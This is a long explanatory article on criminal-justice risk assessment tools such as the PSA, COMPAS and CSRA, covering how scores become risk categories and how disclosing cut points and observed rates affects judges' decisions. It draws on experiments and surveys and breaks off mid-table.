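# How transparency about risk score categories affects human decisions with algorithmic risk assessments

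## How a risk score becomes "low", "medium" or "high"

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool uses recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, to score how likely a person is to miss court, offend again or break the terms of release. Judges consult these tools when setting bail and, in some places, when sentencing. Parole boards, parole officers and prisons use them to decide on release, supervision and programmes. Such forecasts informed American parole decisions as early as the 1920s. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of tools in use worldwide at more than 200.

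Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment tools for bail, sentencing and parole and found that they mostly use simple, classical statistics, often close to a weighted checklist. They identified only one advanced machine learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

A tool predicts an event in a person's records, such as a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed hearing. Which event it predicts matters when interpreting any accuracy figure, because many more people have a new arrest than a new conviction. A score's observed rate is the share of people with that score in past data for whom the event occurred.

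There are three steps between the case file and the decision. First, an algorithm turns the facts of the case into a risk score. The score then falls into a risk category, such as "high". Finally, a local policy ties the category, or the score itself, to a recommended action. Different people control each step, and the judge or parole officer who makes the decision may know a great deal about all three or may see only the final category or recommendation.

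### From case facts to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use in pretrial release decisions, is the easiest tool to follow because its arithmetic is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine facts about the arrested person and the points each one adds to three totals. A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

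| Fact about the person | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction of any kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
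| Prior violent convictions: 1 or 2 / 3 or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years: once / more often | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The developers gave more points to facts with a stronger statistical link to the outcome. They appear to have estimated those links with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

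The first two totals then become scores from 1 to 6. For missed court, 0 points become a score of 1; 1 point, a 2; 2 points, a 3; 3–4 points, a 4; 5–6 points, a 5; and 7 points, a 6. For new arrest, 0 points become a score of 1; 1–2 points, a 2; 3–4 points, a 3; 5–6 points, a 4; 7–8 points, a 5; and 9–13 points, a 6. The violence total becomes a flag, which is present if the total is 4 or more and absent otherwise.

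In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 24-year-old man for theft while an earlier charge is still open. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a sentence and missed one court hearing last year. He gets 4 points for missed court, which gives a score of 4, and 5 points for new arrest, which also gives a score of 4. His 2 points for violence are too few for a flag. At 22 he would have had 7 points for new arrest and a score of 5, so the scoring already divides a continuous quantity, age, at a cutoff before anyone groups the scores into categories.

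COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), measures far more than the PSA. Its core version has 41 scales, some of which predict offending while others describe needs such as housing or work. The scale for general reoffending combines 25 items in a linear equation. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) reports raw scores from −2.84 to 1.87 in the developer's own reference sample. The company publishes little about the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate a raw score by hand as they can with the PSA.

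The third tool, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), is named for "static" facts, which no treatment can change. It uses 22 items on criminal history and demographics and needs no interview, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*, a US Justice Department profile. Its designers intended a computer to score it from existing records.

### From score to category

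A cut point is the score at which one category ends and the next begins. The full set of cut points is the category mapping. The best-known mapping is that of COMPAS, which labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high.

Northpointe set those ten scores by ranking a reference population, which it calls a norm group, by raw score and dividing it into ten groups of equal size. A person with a score of 8 therefore has a higher raw score than roughly 70% of the norm group. In the mixed norm group of 7,381 people, "low" for general reoffending ends at a raw score of −0.4 and "high" begins just above 0.2. The decision to end "low" at 4 is also based on rank, not on a particular probability of arrest. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) treats scores of 1 to 4 as low because they are clearly below "average".

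The agency that buys the tool also influences the categories, since its leadership picks the norm group. The 2012 version offered eight norm groups, divided by sex and by whether the population was in prison, in jail, on probation or a mixture of all three. In a Wisconsin comparison that the privacy group EPIC (2016) obtained through a records request, prisoners' scores rose when measured against a mixed norm group, while the scores of people under community supervision fell. A prisoner's score, and perhaps category, can therefore change even if their record stays the same. The analysts recommended that Wisconsin use its own population as the norm group in future.

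The mapping from scores to labels varies even within COMPAS. On the substance abuse scale, the top label, "highly probable", starts at 5, which counts as medium on the reoffending scale.

A reader who sees only a risk label cannot tell how much rearrest rates vary within that category. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked the COMPAS reoffending scale on probation cases and found rearrest rates of 16.9% for low, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. By individual score, the rates rose from 9.1% at 1 to 64.1% at 10. People who scored 1 therefore had about half the rearrest rate of the "low" category as a whole, and people who scored 10 had a rate about ten percentage points above that of the "high" category.

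California wrote its categories into law. The California Code of Regulations' *California Static Risk Assessment* (2010) lists five, each with a number:

1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. High risk, drug
4. High risk, property
5. High risk, violence

The last three categories are types of offence and are not ranked. A person with value 5 has a greater risk of reoffending with a violent crime. The tool assigns that category first, using a separate violence sub-score, and then sorts everyone else. The outcome named in the regulation is a felony arrest within three years of release to parole.

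California's prison department (CDCR) also reports on the same tool. Its *Statewide Recidivism Report for Individuals Released in Fiscal Year 2020-21* (2026) combines the three high categories into one and counts new convictions for misdemeanours and felonies, whereas the regulation counts felony arrests. The observed conviction rates over three years were 18.4% for low, 41.0% for moderate and 56.4% for high. "High" was also the largest group, with 39.2% of everyone released. The high band in a COMPAS norm group holds about 30% by construction, so the two tools differ in the share of people they label high-risk.

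The standard PSA does not use the words low, medium and high. Kentucky requires risk levels, so it uses a version that prints low, moderate or high, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). A California statute, SB 36, also requires three levels for pretrial tools. To comply, analysts for the San Diego County Sheriff's Office set the cut points of the county's tool using a local sample of 3,953 people on pretrial release, and checked how often people at each cut point went on to miss court or offend.

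Cut points also change over time and differ between groups. For PATTERN, the US federal prison system's risk tool, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* starts the general "high" category at 55 points for men and 53 for women, so a score of 54 is medium for a man but high for a woman. Another Bureau sheet with no version number, *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, starts "high" for men at 44. The scoring may also differ between the two sheets, so a man who scores 50 under one might not score 50 under the other. Even so, a prison officer who remembered the wrong sheet would put a man with 50 points in the wrong category.

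The same person can receive different risk labels from different tools. Greene and colleagues cite Gordon, an Iowa defendant whose pre-sentence report rated him high risk for sexual reoffending on a tool with three categories, while a tool with five categories rated him average risk.

Cut points can reasonably be based on equal-sized groups, observed rates or the three levels called for by a statute, and these methods can place them at different scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of where to draw the line "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

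### From category to action

Local policymakers are mostly responsible for the last step. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that every jurisdiction that adopts the PSA should write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped draw up the equivalent document, according to Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (2021).

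*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid used in a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the recommendation can change sharply at a single cutoff. If the scores for missed court and new arrest are both below 5, the grid recommends a signature bond, meaning release on a signed promise with no money paid in advance. If either score reaches 5, it recommends cash bail. It also recommends cash bail, regardless of those scores, if there is a violence flag, extradition or one of certain serious charges.

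The 24-year-old with two scores of 4 would get the signature bond. If he had missed two recent hearings rather than one, his missed-court total would rise from 4 to 6 points, his score would rise from 4 to 5, and the recommendation would change to cash bail. In New Orleans, the second missed hearing would change nothing. The city's grid sorts pairs of scores into five risk levels, each with its own recommendation, and he would be at level 4 in either case. The violence flag adds one level there. The same tool and the same facts can therefore lead to different advice to the judge, depending on the county.

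Policymakers choose these lines on several grounds, including capacity and principle. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that a local agency's staffing limits how many defendants can receive intensive supervision, and it advises counties to count how many people fall into each cell of their grid. If a cell holds more people than the agency can supervise, the county has to find more staff or send some of those people elsewhere. On principle, *Promoting Success*, current guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, says that the grid should never include detention and should express scores as a likelihood of success.

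California's parole rules attach consequences directly to the CSRA number. Under the California Code of Regulations (2011), a value of 5 is one of the criteria for the highest control classification on parole. A person released without a score counts as a 5 until staff supply one, within five business days. The highest value can therefore mean only that a score is missing. The California Code of Regulations' *Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* also combines the CSRA level with the severity of a parole violation to inform the sanction.

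At sentencing, by contrast, under the California Rules of Court standard *Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), judges should not use assessment results to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. They may use the results when considering whether a person can live safely under supervision.

### Absolute and relative scales

The same label can describe risk on an absolute or a relative scale. On an absolute scale, a score or category stands for a probability, so "high" might mean more than a 35% chance of a new arrest. On a relative scale, it stands for a rank, so "high" means riskier than most of a comparison group.

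The table below uses invented figures. Two towns run the same tool, and each ranks the people arrested there from 1 to 10. The relative label depends only on this rank: 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium, and 8 to 10 is high. The absolute label uses fixed thresholds: a risk below 15% is low, 15% to 35% is medium, and above 35% is high.

| Score | Relative label, both towns | Observed rate, Town A | Absolute label, Town A | Observed rate, Town B | Absolute label, Town B |
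|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Low | 5% | Low | 20% | Medium |
| 5–7 | Medium | 12% | Low | 40% | High |
| 8–10 | High | 25% | Medium | 60% | High |

When labels are based on rank, a person labeled "high" in Town A has a 25% chance of a new arrest, while a person labeled "medium" in Town B has a 40% chance. A judge who moved from one town to the other and kept interpreting "high" the same way would misjudge the risk of nearly everyone, even though the tool ranks people correctly in both towns.

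The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* states that COMPAS scores "can only be interpreted in a relative sense". It gives the example of a norm group full of very violent offenders, in which a low score would not show a low risk of violence. The CSRA is closer to an absolute measure because its regulation refers to a likelihood of felony arrest, but the regulation gives no percentage for any of the five categories. The PSA is harder to classify. Its scores depend on fixed points and not on a comparison group, so a 4 always reflects the same totals, but the 4 is not itself a probability. To get a probability from any of the three tools, a reader needs observed rates from a population similar to the one being assessed.

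### What the decision-maker gets to see

A tool's output can reach a judge or parole officer with more or less of this background attached. There are four main degrees of disclosure, each adding something to the one before:

1. The label only: "high risk".
2. The score and the label: "8, high risk".
3. The score, the label and the cut points: "8 out of 10, high risk; high covers 8 to 10".
4. All of these with observed rates: the same line, followed by "54% of past people in this category had a new arrest".

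Mapping disclosure begins at the third degree. It means telling the decision-maker the cut points, the observed rates, or both. Cut points show that an 8 only just counts as high, while observed rates show how often people in the category had a new arrest. Cut points on a relative scale don't give that information. An experimenter might also print an observed rate beside a bare label and leave out the score and the cut points. That design falls between the degrees, so the only safe course is to describe exactly what the decision-maker saw.

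Real documents fall at different degrees on this list. The California Rules of Court define a "risk score" as a descriptive evaluation that may consist of a term like "high", which is the first degree. An advisory comment warns that a report containing only such a term may mislead the court. Northpointe's sample report, *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, reaches the third degree. It shows bars along a scale from 1 to 10 with the headings low, medium and high above it, so an attentive reader can see where each band ends, but it gives no observed rates.

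PSA reports do not fit the list neatly, because they normally give scores without verbal labels. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to print the person's result on each of the nine factors along with the three separate results. The judge can therefore see the first step, from facts to score, and learn why a defendant has a 4, but not how often people with a 4 miss court.

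Judges may also receive a recommendation, which is the output of the third step, or details about factors and weights. Either can accompany any degree of disclosure, and its effect can easily be mistaken for the effect of disclosure. In the Dane County experiment, the judge received all three scores, the recommendation and the underlying factors in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In the other half, the judge received neither scores nor a recommendation, but sometimes saw a few of the factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore define the treatment as the scores and the recommendation together. Comparing the two halves can measure how that package affected the judge's decisions, but it cannot isolate the effect of knowing the mapping. The PSA's weights and cut points are public, but that does not help isolate this effect, because the judge could have looked them up in both halves.

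## What knowing the mapping should change, in theory

Knowing the mapping can help a judge only if it changes her decisions. An invented example makes it possible to count those changes. A judge is deciding whether to detain each of 300 people before trial, and a tool has labelled all of them medium. Medium covers scores of 5, 6 and 7, with 100 people at each score. The observed rates of new arrest are 35% at a score of 5, 45% at 6 and 55% at 7. The judge detains people whose probability of a new arrest is above 50%, her decision threshold.

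A judge's threshold for detention reflects how the judge weighs two harms. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have had no new arrest, and C the harm of a new crime by someone released. Detention does less expected harm than release when the probability is above D / (D + C). A judge with a threshold of 50% considers the two errors equally bad, so it is fair to count them together in one total. A judge with a threshold of 25% considers a new crime three times as bad as a needless detention.

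### One category, three kinds of disclosure

Suppose first that the judge sees only the word "medium". She has to estimate the probability of a new arrest herself, and she correctly guesses the average, 45%. She releases all 300 people, and 135 of them have a new arrest. By her own rule, she was wrong to release the 100 people who scored 7, and she would have detained them if she had known their rate.

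If she also sees the score and the cut points, she reads "7, medium; medium covers 5 to 7". She can tell that this person is at the top of the band and presumably riskier than the average person in it, but she has to guess how much riskier. If she assumes that each step on the scale adds two percentage points, she puts a 7 at 47% and releases everyone, as before. If she assumes ten points, she happens to be right. If she assumes that risk rises evenly across the band from 40% to 70%, she puts a 6 at 55% and a 7 at 65%, and detains both groups.

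With the observed rate for each score, no guessing is left. She detains the people who scored 7 and releases the rest.

| What the judge sees | Whom she detains | Needless detentions | New arrests after release | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, read as 45% | Nobody | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Score and cut points, steps guessed too small | Nobody | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Score and cut points, band guessed as 40–70% | Scores 6 and 7 | 100 | 35 | 135 |
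| Score and observed rate for each score | Score 7 | 45 | 80 | 125 |

She makes only ten fewer errors in 300 cases because 55% is close to her threshold, so detention is the right call only slightly more often than release among the people who scored 7. The mix of errors changes much more than the total. Compared with releasing everyone, she prevents 55 new arrests and needlessly detains 45 people.

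The gain also depends on where her threshold lies. A judge with a threshold of 30% would detain all 300 people whether she knew the average or the separate rates, and a judge with a threshold of 60% would release them all. Finer information about a category can change an accurate judge's decisions only when her threshold falls inside the category's range of risk. Printing one observed rate for the whole category, 45%, would not help the judge in the example because she needs the rate for each score.

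In a close parallel from medicine, Humpherys (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, sets out when an AI's most likely label and its full set of probabilities lead to the same decision. In his hypothetical breast-imaging case they lead to different decisions, because the most likely category is "probably benign" but the patient's overall cancer risk is above the ceiling that defines that category.

### When the judge misreads the label

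So far the judge has guessed the average correctly. Suppose she moves to another court, where a different tool labels 100 people "high" and the observed rate for that category is 30%. She sees only the label and assumes that the three labels split the probability scale into thirds, so she takes "high" to mean above 67% and detains all 100. Seventy of them would have had no new arrest. If she had known the rate, she would have released everyone, and 30 would have had a new arrest. Her errors would have fallen from 70 to 30 in only 100 cases, a far larger gain than in the first court.

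Cut points would not have corrected her mistake. If the report had read "8 out of 10, high; high covers 8 to 10", she could still have believed that high means above 67%. A cut point is a position on the tool's own scale, and she doesn't know how to convert that scale to a probability. The extra detail might even have strengthened her mistake, since 8 out of 10 looks a lot like 80%. An observed rate is in the same unit as her threshold, so she can compare 30% with 50% directly.

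The exception is an absolute scale whose cut points are probabilities. If the report stated that "high" starts at a 25% chance of a new arrest, she would at least have to give up her guess of 67%.

### Why an ideal reasoner never does worse with more detail

The mathematician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. A judge who has the score and the mapping can work out the label, but she couldn't work out the score from the label. She can therefore always make the same decision she would have made with the label alone, and the score may give her better options.

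A judge who knows that a group's probability of a new arrest is p errs with probability p if she releases and 1 − p if she detains, so she picks the option less likely to be wrong. In the example, a judge who knows only the label faces one group at 45% and errs 45% of the time. If she knows the separate rates, she errs 35%, 45% and 45% of the time on the three scores, an average of 41.7%. Choosing separately for each score can never produce a higher average error rate than choosing once for the whole category.

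The proof assumes a reasoner who knows what each score means, combines it correctly with everything else she knows about the case, and spends no effort doing so.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that merging scores into categories can also create a motive to discriminate. They study decision-makers who put different people into one cell and treat everyone in it as the cell's average. Even if group membership doesn't help predict risk once the full facts are known, it becomes a useful clue when the cell hides them.

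In the invented court, suppose that 90 of the 300 people rated medium belong to a disadvantaged group, and that 10 of them scored 5, 20 scored 6 and 60 scored 7. Their average rate is 50.6%, compared with 42.6% for the other 210. A judge who sees only "medium" but knows these group averages would detain all 90 and release all 210. Her expected errors would fall only from 135 to 134, but she would detain 30 people from the disadvantaged group whose scores put them below her threshold and release 40 people from the other group whose scores put them above it. If she could see the scores and their rates, knowing group membership would add nothing.

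Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that, for any such simplification, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group. Their proof covers simplifications that group people who share certain facts and ignore all other facts about them. Score bands group people by their total score instead, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, although the incentive in the example is the same.

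### Why a real judge might

Observed rates are estimates, and splitting a category into single scores makes them less precise because each rate is based on fewer people. If the 55% for a score of 7 comes from 50 past defendants, its 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 69%. If the 45% for the whole category comes from 150 defendants, the interval is about 37% to 53%. An ideal reasoner would allow for this uncertainty, but a judge who treats 55% as exact may detain people because arrests in an old sample happened to be unusually high.

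People can also exaggerate small differences. Cen, Siderius and colleagues note in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that people often prefer a drug reported as 97% effective to one reported as 96.9% effective, even though the first figure might be 96.5% rounded up. Suppose a judge with a detention threshold of 60% sees the scores and exaggerates the gap between them, so that she treats a 7 as a 70% risk. She detains 100 people who scored 7, although their true rate is 55%. Had she seen only the label and correctly read it as 45%, she would have released them, as her own rule requires, so the finer information made her decisions worse. A number already seen can also pull later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring.

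Time also matters, because a judge with a long list of bail hearings has little time to work out how a 6 differs from a 7. Precise advice may also reduce the effort people put into their own enquiries. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the probability at 50%.

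A person may also give the tool too little weight. Suppose a judge always settles halfway between her own impression and the tool's figure. A defendant has a score of 7, which means a 55% risk, but her own impression is 40%. She arrives at 47.5% and releases him. If she were told only that his risk is above 50%, that statement would cover scores of 7 to 10. If the average rate across those scores is 70%, she would settle halfway between 40% and 70%, at 55%, and detain him. She would have less information but would reach the decision that the tool's original figure of 55% supported. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether her impression reflected relevant information that the tool did not use.

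### The calibrated coarsening experiment

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) built a method on this idea and tested it on about 150 American loan specialists. The title refers to merging scores into fewer groups ("coarsening") and choosing the boundary deliberately ("calibrated").

In their method, the designer converts the tool's score into an accurate probability, decides how bad each kind of error is, and puts the cut where someone who knew only the score would switch from one action to the other. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the cut goes at a probability of 50%. In the invented court, that cut would fall between scores of 6 and 7, inside the category the tool calls medium.

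Moving the cut changes which cases get a favourable message. It also changes how many people follow the message, because "above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%". Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the switching point is close to the best place for a single cut if small shifts in the cut don't greatly change who follows the message, and if the people who follow it see cases much like everyone else's. The proof doesn't guarantee that the best cut beats the full score when the designer cannot know what the person already thinks about each case, so that had to be tested.

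The specialists judged simplified versions of real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for each correct decision. A decision was correct if they approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or denied one that the borrower did not. They had no AI in one condition, and in another they saw the AI's score, which was its estimated probability of repayment from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70.

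| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the score perfectly would have been right 82% of the time. The cut at 50 closed about a third of the gap between specialists' accuracy with the full score and that 82%. After adjusting for which applications each specialist happened to see, the cut at 50 led the full score by about three points. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The cuts at 30 and 70 were about as good as no AI, so the benefit came from the position of the cut rather than from simplicity itself.

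The specialists had relied too much on their own reading of the application, as the halfway judge does. At the end, 69 of the 149 who finished chose the full score, 45 chose a cut and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with a cut chose the full score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong told participants where each cut was, how the AI performed at that cut and what share of all applicants repaid, so a participant who read "above 50" knew what it meant. The experiment compares coarse and fine messages, both of them explained. Neither condition matches the situation of a judge who reads an unexplained "high", so the result is not evidence for hiding the mapping.

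### What would have to hold in court

The cut at 50 was right because the bonus made both errors equally costly. No court has agreed on how to weigh a needless detention against a new crime, and judges' thresholds differ. A judge who detains at 30% gains little from learning whether a defendant's risk is above or below 50%, because a risk below 50% could be 45% or 5%. Existing categories are also unlikely to have the right cut points by chance. The rank-based cut points of COMPAS could just as easily resemble the unhelpful cuts at 30 and 70.

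The AI in the loan experiment also had all the information the specialists had, and their own reading added nothing to its score, so following it was always the best policy. A judge hears lawyers argue and may learn about a new job or a threat to a witness, none of which is in the score. She needs to know how strong the tool's evidence is to weigh it against her own, and a single cutoff removes that information. Dreyfuss and Hoong planned further experiments in which people have private information of this kind.

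Outcome data are also incomplete, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they approve and courts see new arrests only among the people they release. This mattered little in the experiment because the test applications came from the same pool as the AI's training data. But a court that wanted to set a category boundary at a true risk of 50% would need to know the risk of people like those it has been detaining, whose behaviour on release it has never observed.

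Agarwal and colleagues supply the main contrary evidence. They asked members of the American public to judge whether statements were true, with a search link to help. Participants were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's exact probability, and 72.5% of the time when they saw only the average for whichever of three bands it fell into (24%, 57% or 81%). With no AI assessment, they were right 68.9% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points, so it would have detected a four-point advantage like the one in the loan experiment.

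These participants were more like judges than the loan specialists were in having useful knowledge of their own, though the loan specialists were closer to judges in being professionals doing a familiar task. The two experiments suggest that using a few well-placed bands with stated rates may reduce accuracy only slightly, but they give no strong reason to expect such bands to improve on the full score in court.

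Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated that fitting the cutoff to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial of personalised cutoffs with 200 to 300 loan staff. The trial was still under way at its last update in May 2025.

Personalised cuts would be hard to defend in a courthouse, where two judges could receive different messages about the same defendant. Cen and colleagues object to tuning an AI's output to its user, partly because people end up with different versions of reality and may stop trusting the tool once they discover the adjustment. A single public cut largely avoids this objection, because the message is true and everyone can check it. Cen and colleagues would rather have developers state what each output means and let users draw the conclusion.

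### Who settles the trade-off

Every cutoff in these examples trades one kind of error for another, and Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) ask in *Code is law* who has the authority to make that trade. American federal law allows detention on grounds of dangerousness only on clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions will reasonably assure other people's safety. That requires a prediction, which can be wrong in either direction. For a given tool, a lower cutoff means fewer new crimes but more needless detentions. No cutoff is neutral, because even one that minimises total errors treats the two kinds as equally bad. They argue that this choice belongs to legislatures and, where the constitution allows, to courts. If judges act on a company's labels, the company has made the choice for them, without a vote and out of public view.

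They tested the effects of different cutoff scores using records from Broward County, Florida, obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. The full set covered 5,759 defendants, with their COMPAS scores and whether each committed a new crime within two years. In a test sample of 1,440, they counted the errors an imaginary judge would make by detaining everyone at or above a given score.

| Detain at or above | Needless detentions | Released and reoffended | Total errors |
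|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| 7 | 239 | 275 | 514 |

Lowering the cutoff for detention from 7 to 4 prevents 202 people from reoffending while free and needlessly detains 338 more. Preferring the lower cutoff means accepting about 1.7 needless detentions for each reoffender stopped. At 4, most of the people detained would not have reoffended, and even at 7, exactly half would not have. Engel and colleagues doubt that this meets the standard of clear and convincing evidence. A cutoff of 9 produced the fewest total errors.

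These figures have three limitations. Engel and colleagues describe their two cutoffs as medium and high, but in the published COMPAS mapping medium starts at 5 and high at 8. Those cutoffs would produce somewhat fewer needless detentions and more missed reoffenders. The counts also cover two years, which is longer than many people wait for trial, so they overstate how many would reoffend in the period a bail judge has to consider. Finally, the test measures what would happen if a judge obeyed the score, without using any real decisions.

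Engel and colleagues also trained a model to correct the COMPAS predictions and minimise total errors. Following its predictions would have meant releasing 82% of the people who did not reoffend, but detaining only 39% of those who did. The researchers don't recommend it over the original. A legislature might find it unacceptable to miss so many reoffenders, and they object that no legislature has had the chance to decide.

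The best reply is that judges remain free to depart from the label. Engel and colleagues report Northpointe's position as being that COMPAS only assesses risk and the judge draws the conclusion, so on this view the company has settled nothing. A judge who thinks needless detention is worse than new crime can release people labelled high, and she can rely on anything she learns at the hearing.

A judge who sees only the three labels is free to reject the label for any individual, but whoever sets the cut points limits the rules she can base on the tool. She can detain nobody, only those labeled high, those labeled high or medium, or everyone. In the invented court, the threshold she wants falls between 6 and 7, where no label ends. In the Broward data, the threshold with the fewest errors falls in the middle of the "high" category. Without the scores and their observed rates, she cannot tell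 which individuals her own threshold would have her treat differently.

Disclosing the mapping therefore addresses part of the complaint. Cut points and scores let the judge draw her own line at 7 or 9, and observed rates for each score let her see how often that line would produce each kind of error. Disclosure does not meet the demand for democratic authority, since a judge can know exactly where "high" begins even if no elected body has approved it. The reply also depends on judges using their freedom, and evidence from working courts is needed to show how far recommendations influence them in practice.

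## What people take the labels to mean when no mapping is given

Researchers have tested what judges, probation officers and clinicians take labels such as "medium" and "high" to mean when no definition is given. Some studies gave people a label and asked for a percentage, while others gave percentages and asked for a label.

### Judges and probation officers in juvenile cases

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What’s Risk Got to Do With It*, surveyed 309 juvenile justice staff from 26 American states. About 79% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. Each read a short invented case about Michael, a 15-year-old facing court after his first arrest, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his race (Black or White) and his risk category (low, moderate, high or very high). They took the four labels from a widely used juvenile tool, the Youth Level of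 Service/Case Management Inventory. Participants saw the label alone, with no score, cut points or observed rates.

Participants then estimated the probability that Michael would commit another crime in the following year. Later in the survey, they made similar estimates for a generic youth, knowing only the label, and this time each participant gave an estimate for all four labels.

| Label | Michael, average estimate | Michael, lowest to highest estimate | Generic youth, any new crime | Generic youth, violent crime |
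|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0–50% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5–80% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 0–81% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 30–91% | 73% | 57% |

The average estimates rise with the label, so participants understood the order of the categories. They agreed far less about the probability each label represented. When Michael was labeled "high" risk, one participant thought he had no chance of reoffending, and another put his chance at 81%. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between courts, since a probation officer in Ohio and one in Utah could have different local youths in mind, but those differences are unlikely to explain an estimate of zero for a "high" label.

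Michael's race made a small difference to the estimates. Across all labels, participants gave the White Michael a 41% chance of reoffending and the Black Michael 36%. Estimates also differed by participants' occupation. For a generic youth labeled "high", probation staff estimated 61% and judges 56%.

Participants' estimates for Michael were almost the same for "high" and "very high", but their estimates for the generic youth were 12 points apart. "High" is the top category in most of the participants' own tools, so someone who saw only that word may have taken it for the top of the scale. Someone who rated all four labels in a row would have had a reason to spread their estimates out. Michael's clean record may also have held the estimates down. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

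McPhee and colleagues did not have observed rates for each category, so they could not calculate how wrong the estimates were. The nearest figures they cite are rearrest rates of 16% to 40% within two to three years for youths with no earlier contact with the justice system. Average estimates of 51% and 55% within one year look high compared with that range, but the range covers youths at every risk level, and the rates for those in the top categories should be above average. The researchers' view that staff often overestimate the risk is therefore plausible but unproven.

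Some participants also seem to have been wrong about what their own tools report. Thirty-three said local risk reports gave a percentage likelihood of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such data.

The researchers excluded from these answers 221 other people who failed an attention check about Michael's age, gender, race or risk level, including 123 who missed the question about his risk level. Real staff who skim a report may get less from the label than the table suggests.

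### Did the estimates explain the decision to confine?

In the second half of the vignette, participants read about Michael's home life, schooling and mental health, and learned that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation. They said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend doing so. The average likelihood was 10.5%. Most preferred milder responses, such as a substance use evaluation. Participants' choice of sanction did not differ significantly by risk level.

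McPhee and colleagues tested whether the label affected placement through participants' own estimates. Each step up in risk level raised the estimate by about 18.5 points, and each ten-point rise in the estimate was associated with an increase of about two points in the likelihood of placement. Among participants who gave the same estimate, the label was not significantly associated with placement. The researchers conclude that staff acted on their own interpretation of the category.

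That conclusion needs some caution. The researchers randomised the label, but participants supplied their own estimates, so a harsher person might both expect more reoffending and favour placement without the first causing the second. The link was also weak, with the model accounting for about 4% of the variation in placement answers (R² = 0.04). The published direct and total effects of the label are both −1.53 points per risk level, but with an indirect effect of 3.50 points, the total should be about +2. It is therefore unclear how much the label changed placement overall.

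### The federal pretrial categories

Officers in the federal courts use the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) to turn 11 facts about an adult defendant into a score from 0 to 15, which falls into one of five numbered categories. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4* cites a comparison from *Layers of Bias* (Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, 2018) between the observed rates for each category and an intuitive reading in which the five categories divide the range from 0% to 100% into equal fifths. The equal fifths are an assumption about what judges "might intuitively guess", not estimates collected from judges.

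*Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, 2018), a study by the courts' own researchers, reports the actual rates for 85,369 defendants, who spent an average of 11 months on pretrial release. The table compares these rates with the assumed reading. The broad measure counts anyone who was arrested again, missed court or had their release revoked. The narrow measure leaves out revocations, which can follow a breach of release conditions without any new offence.

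| Category | Scores | Assumed reading | Observed rate, broad | Observed rate, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | 0–20% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
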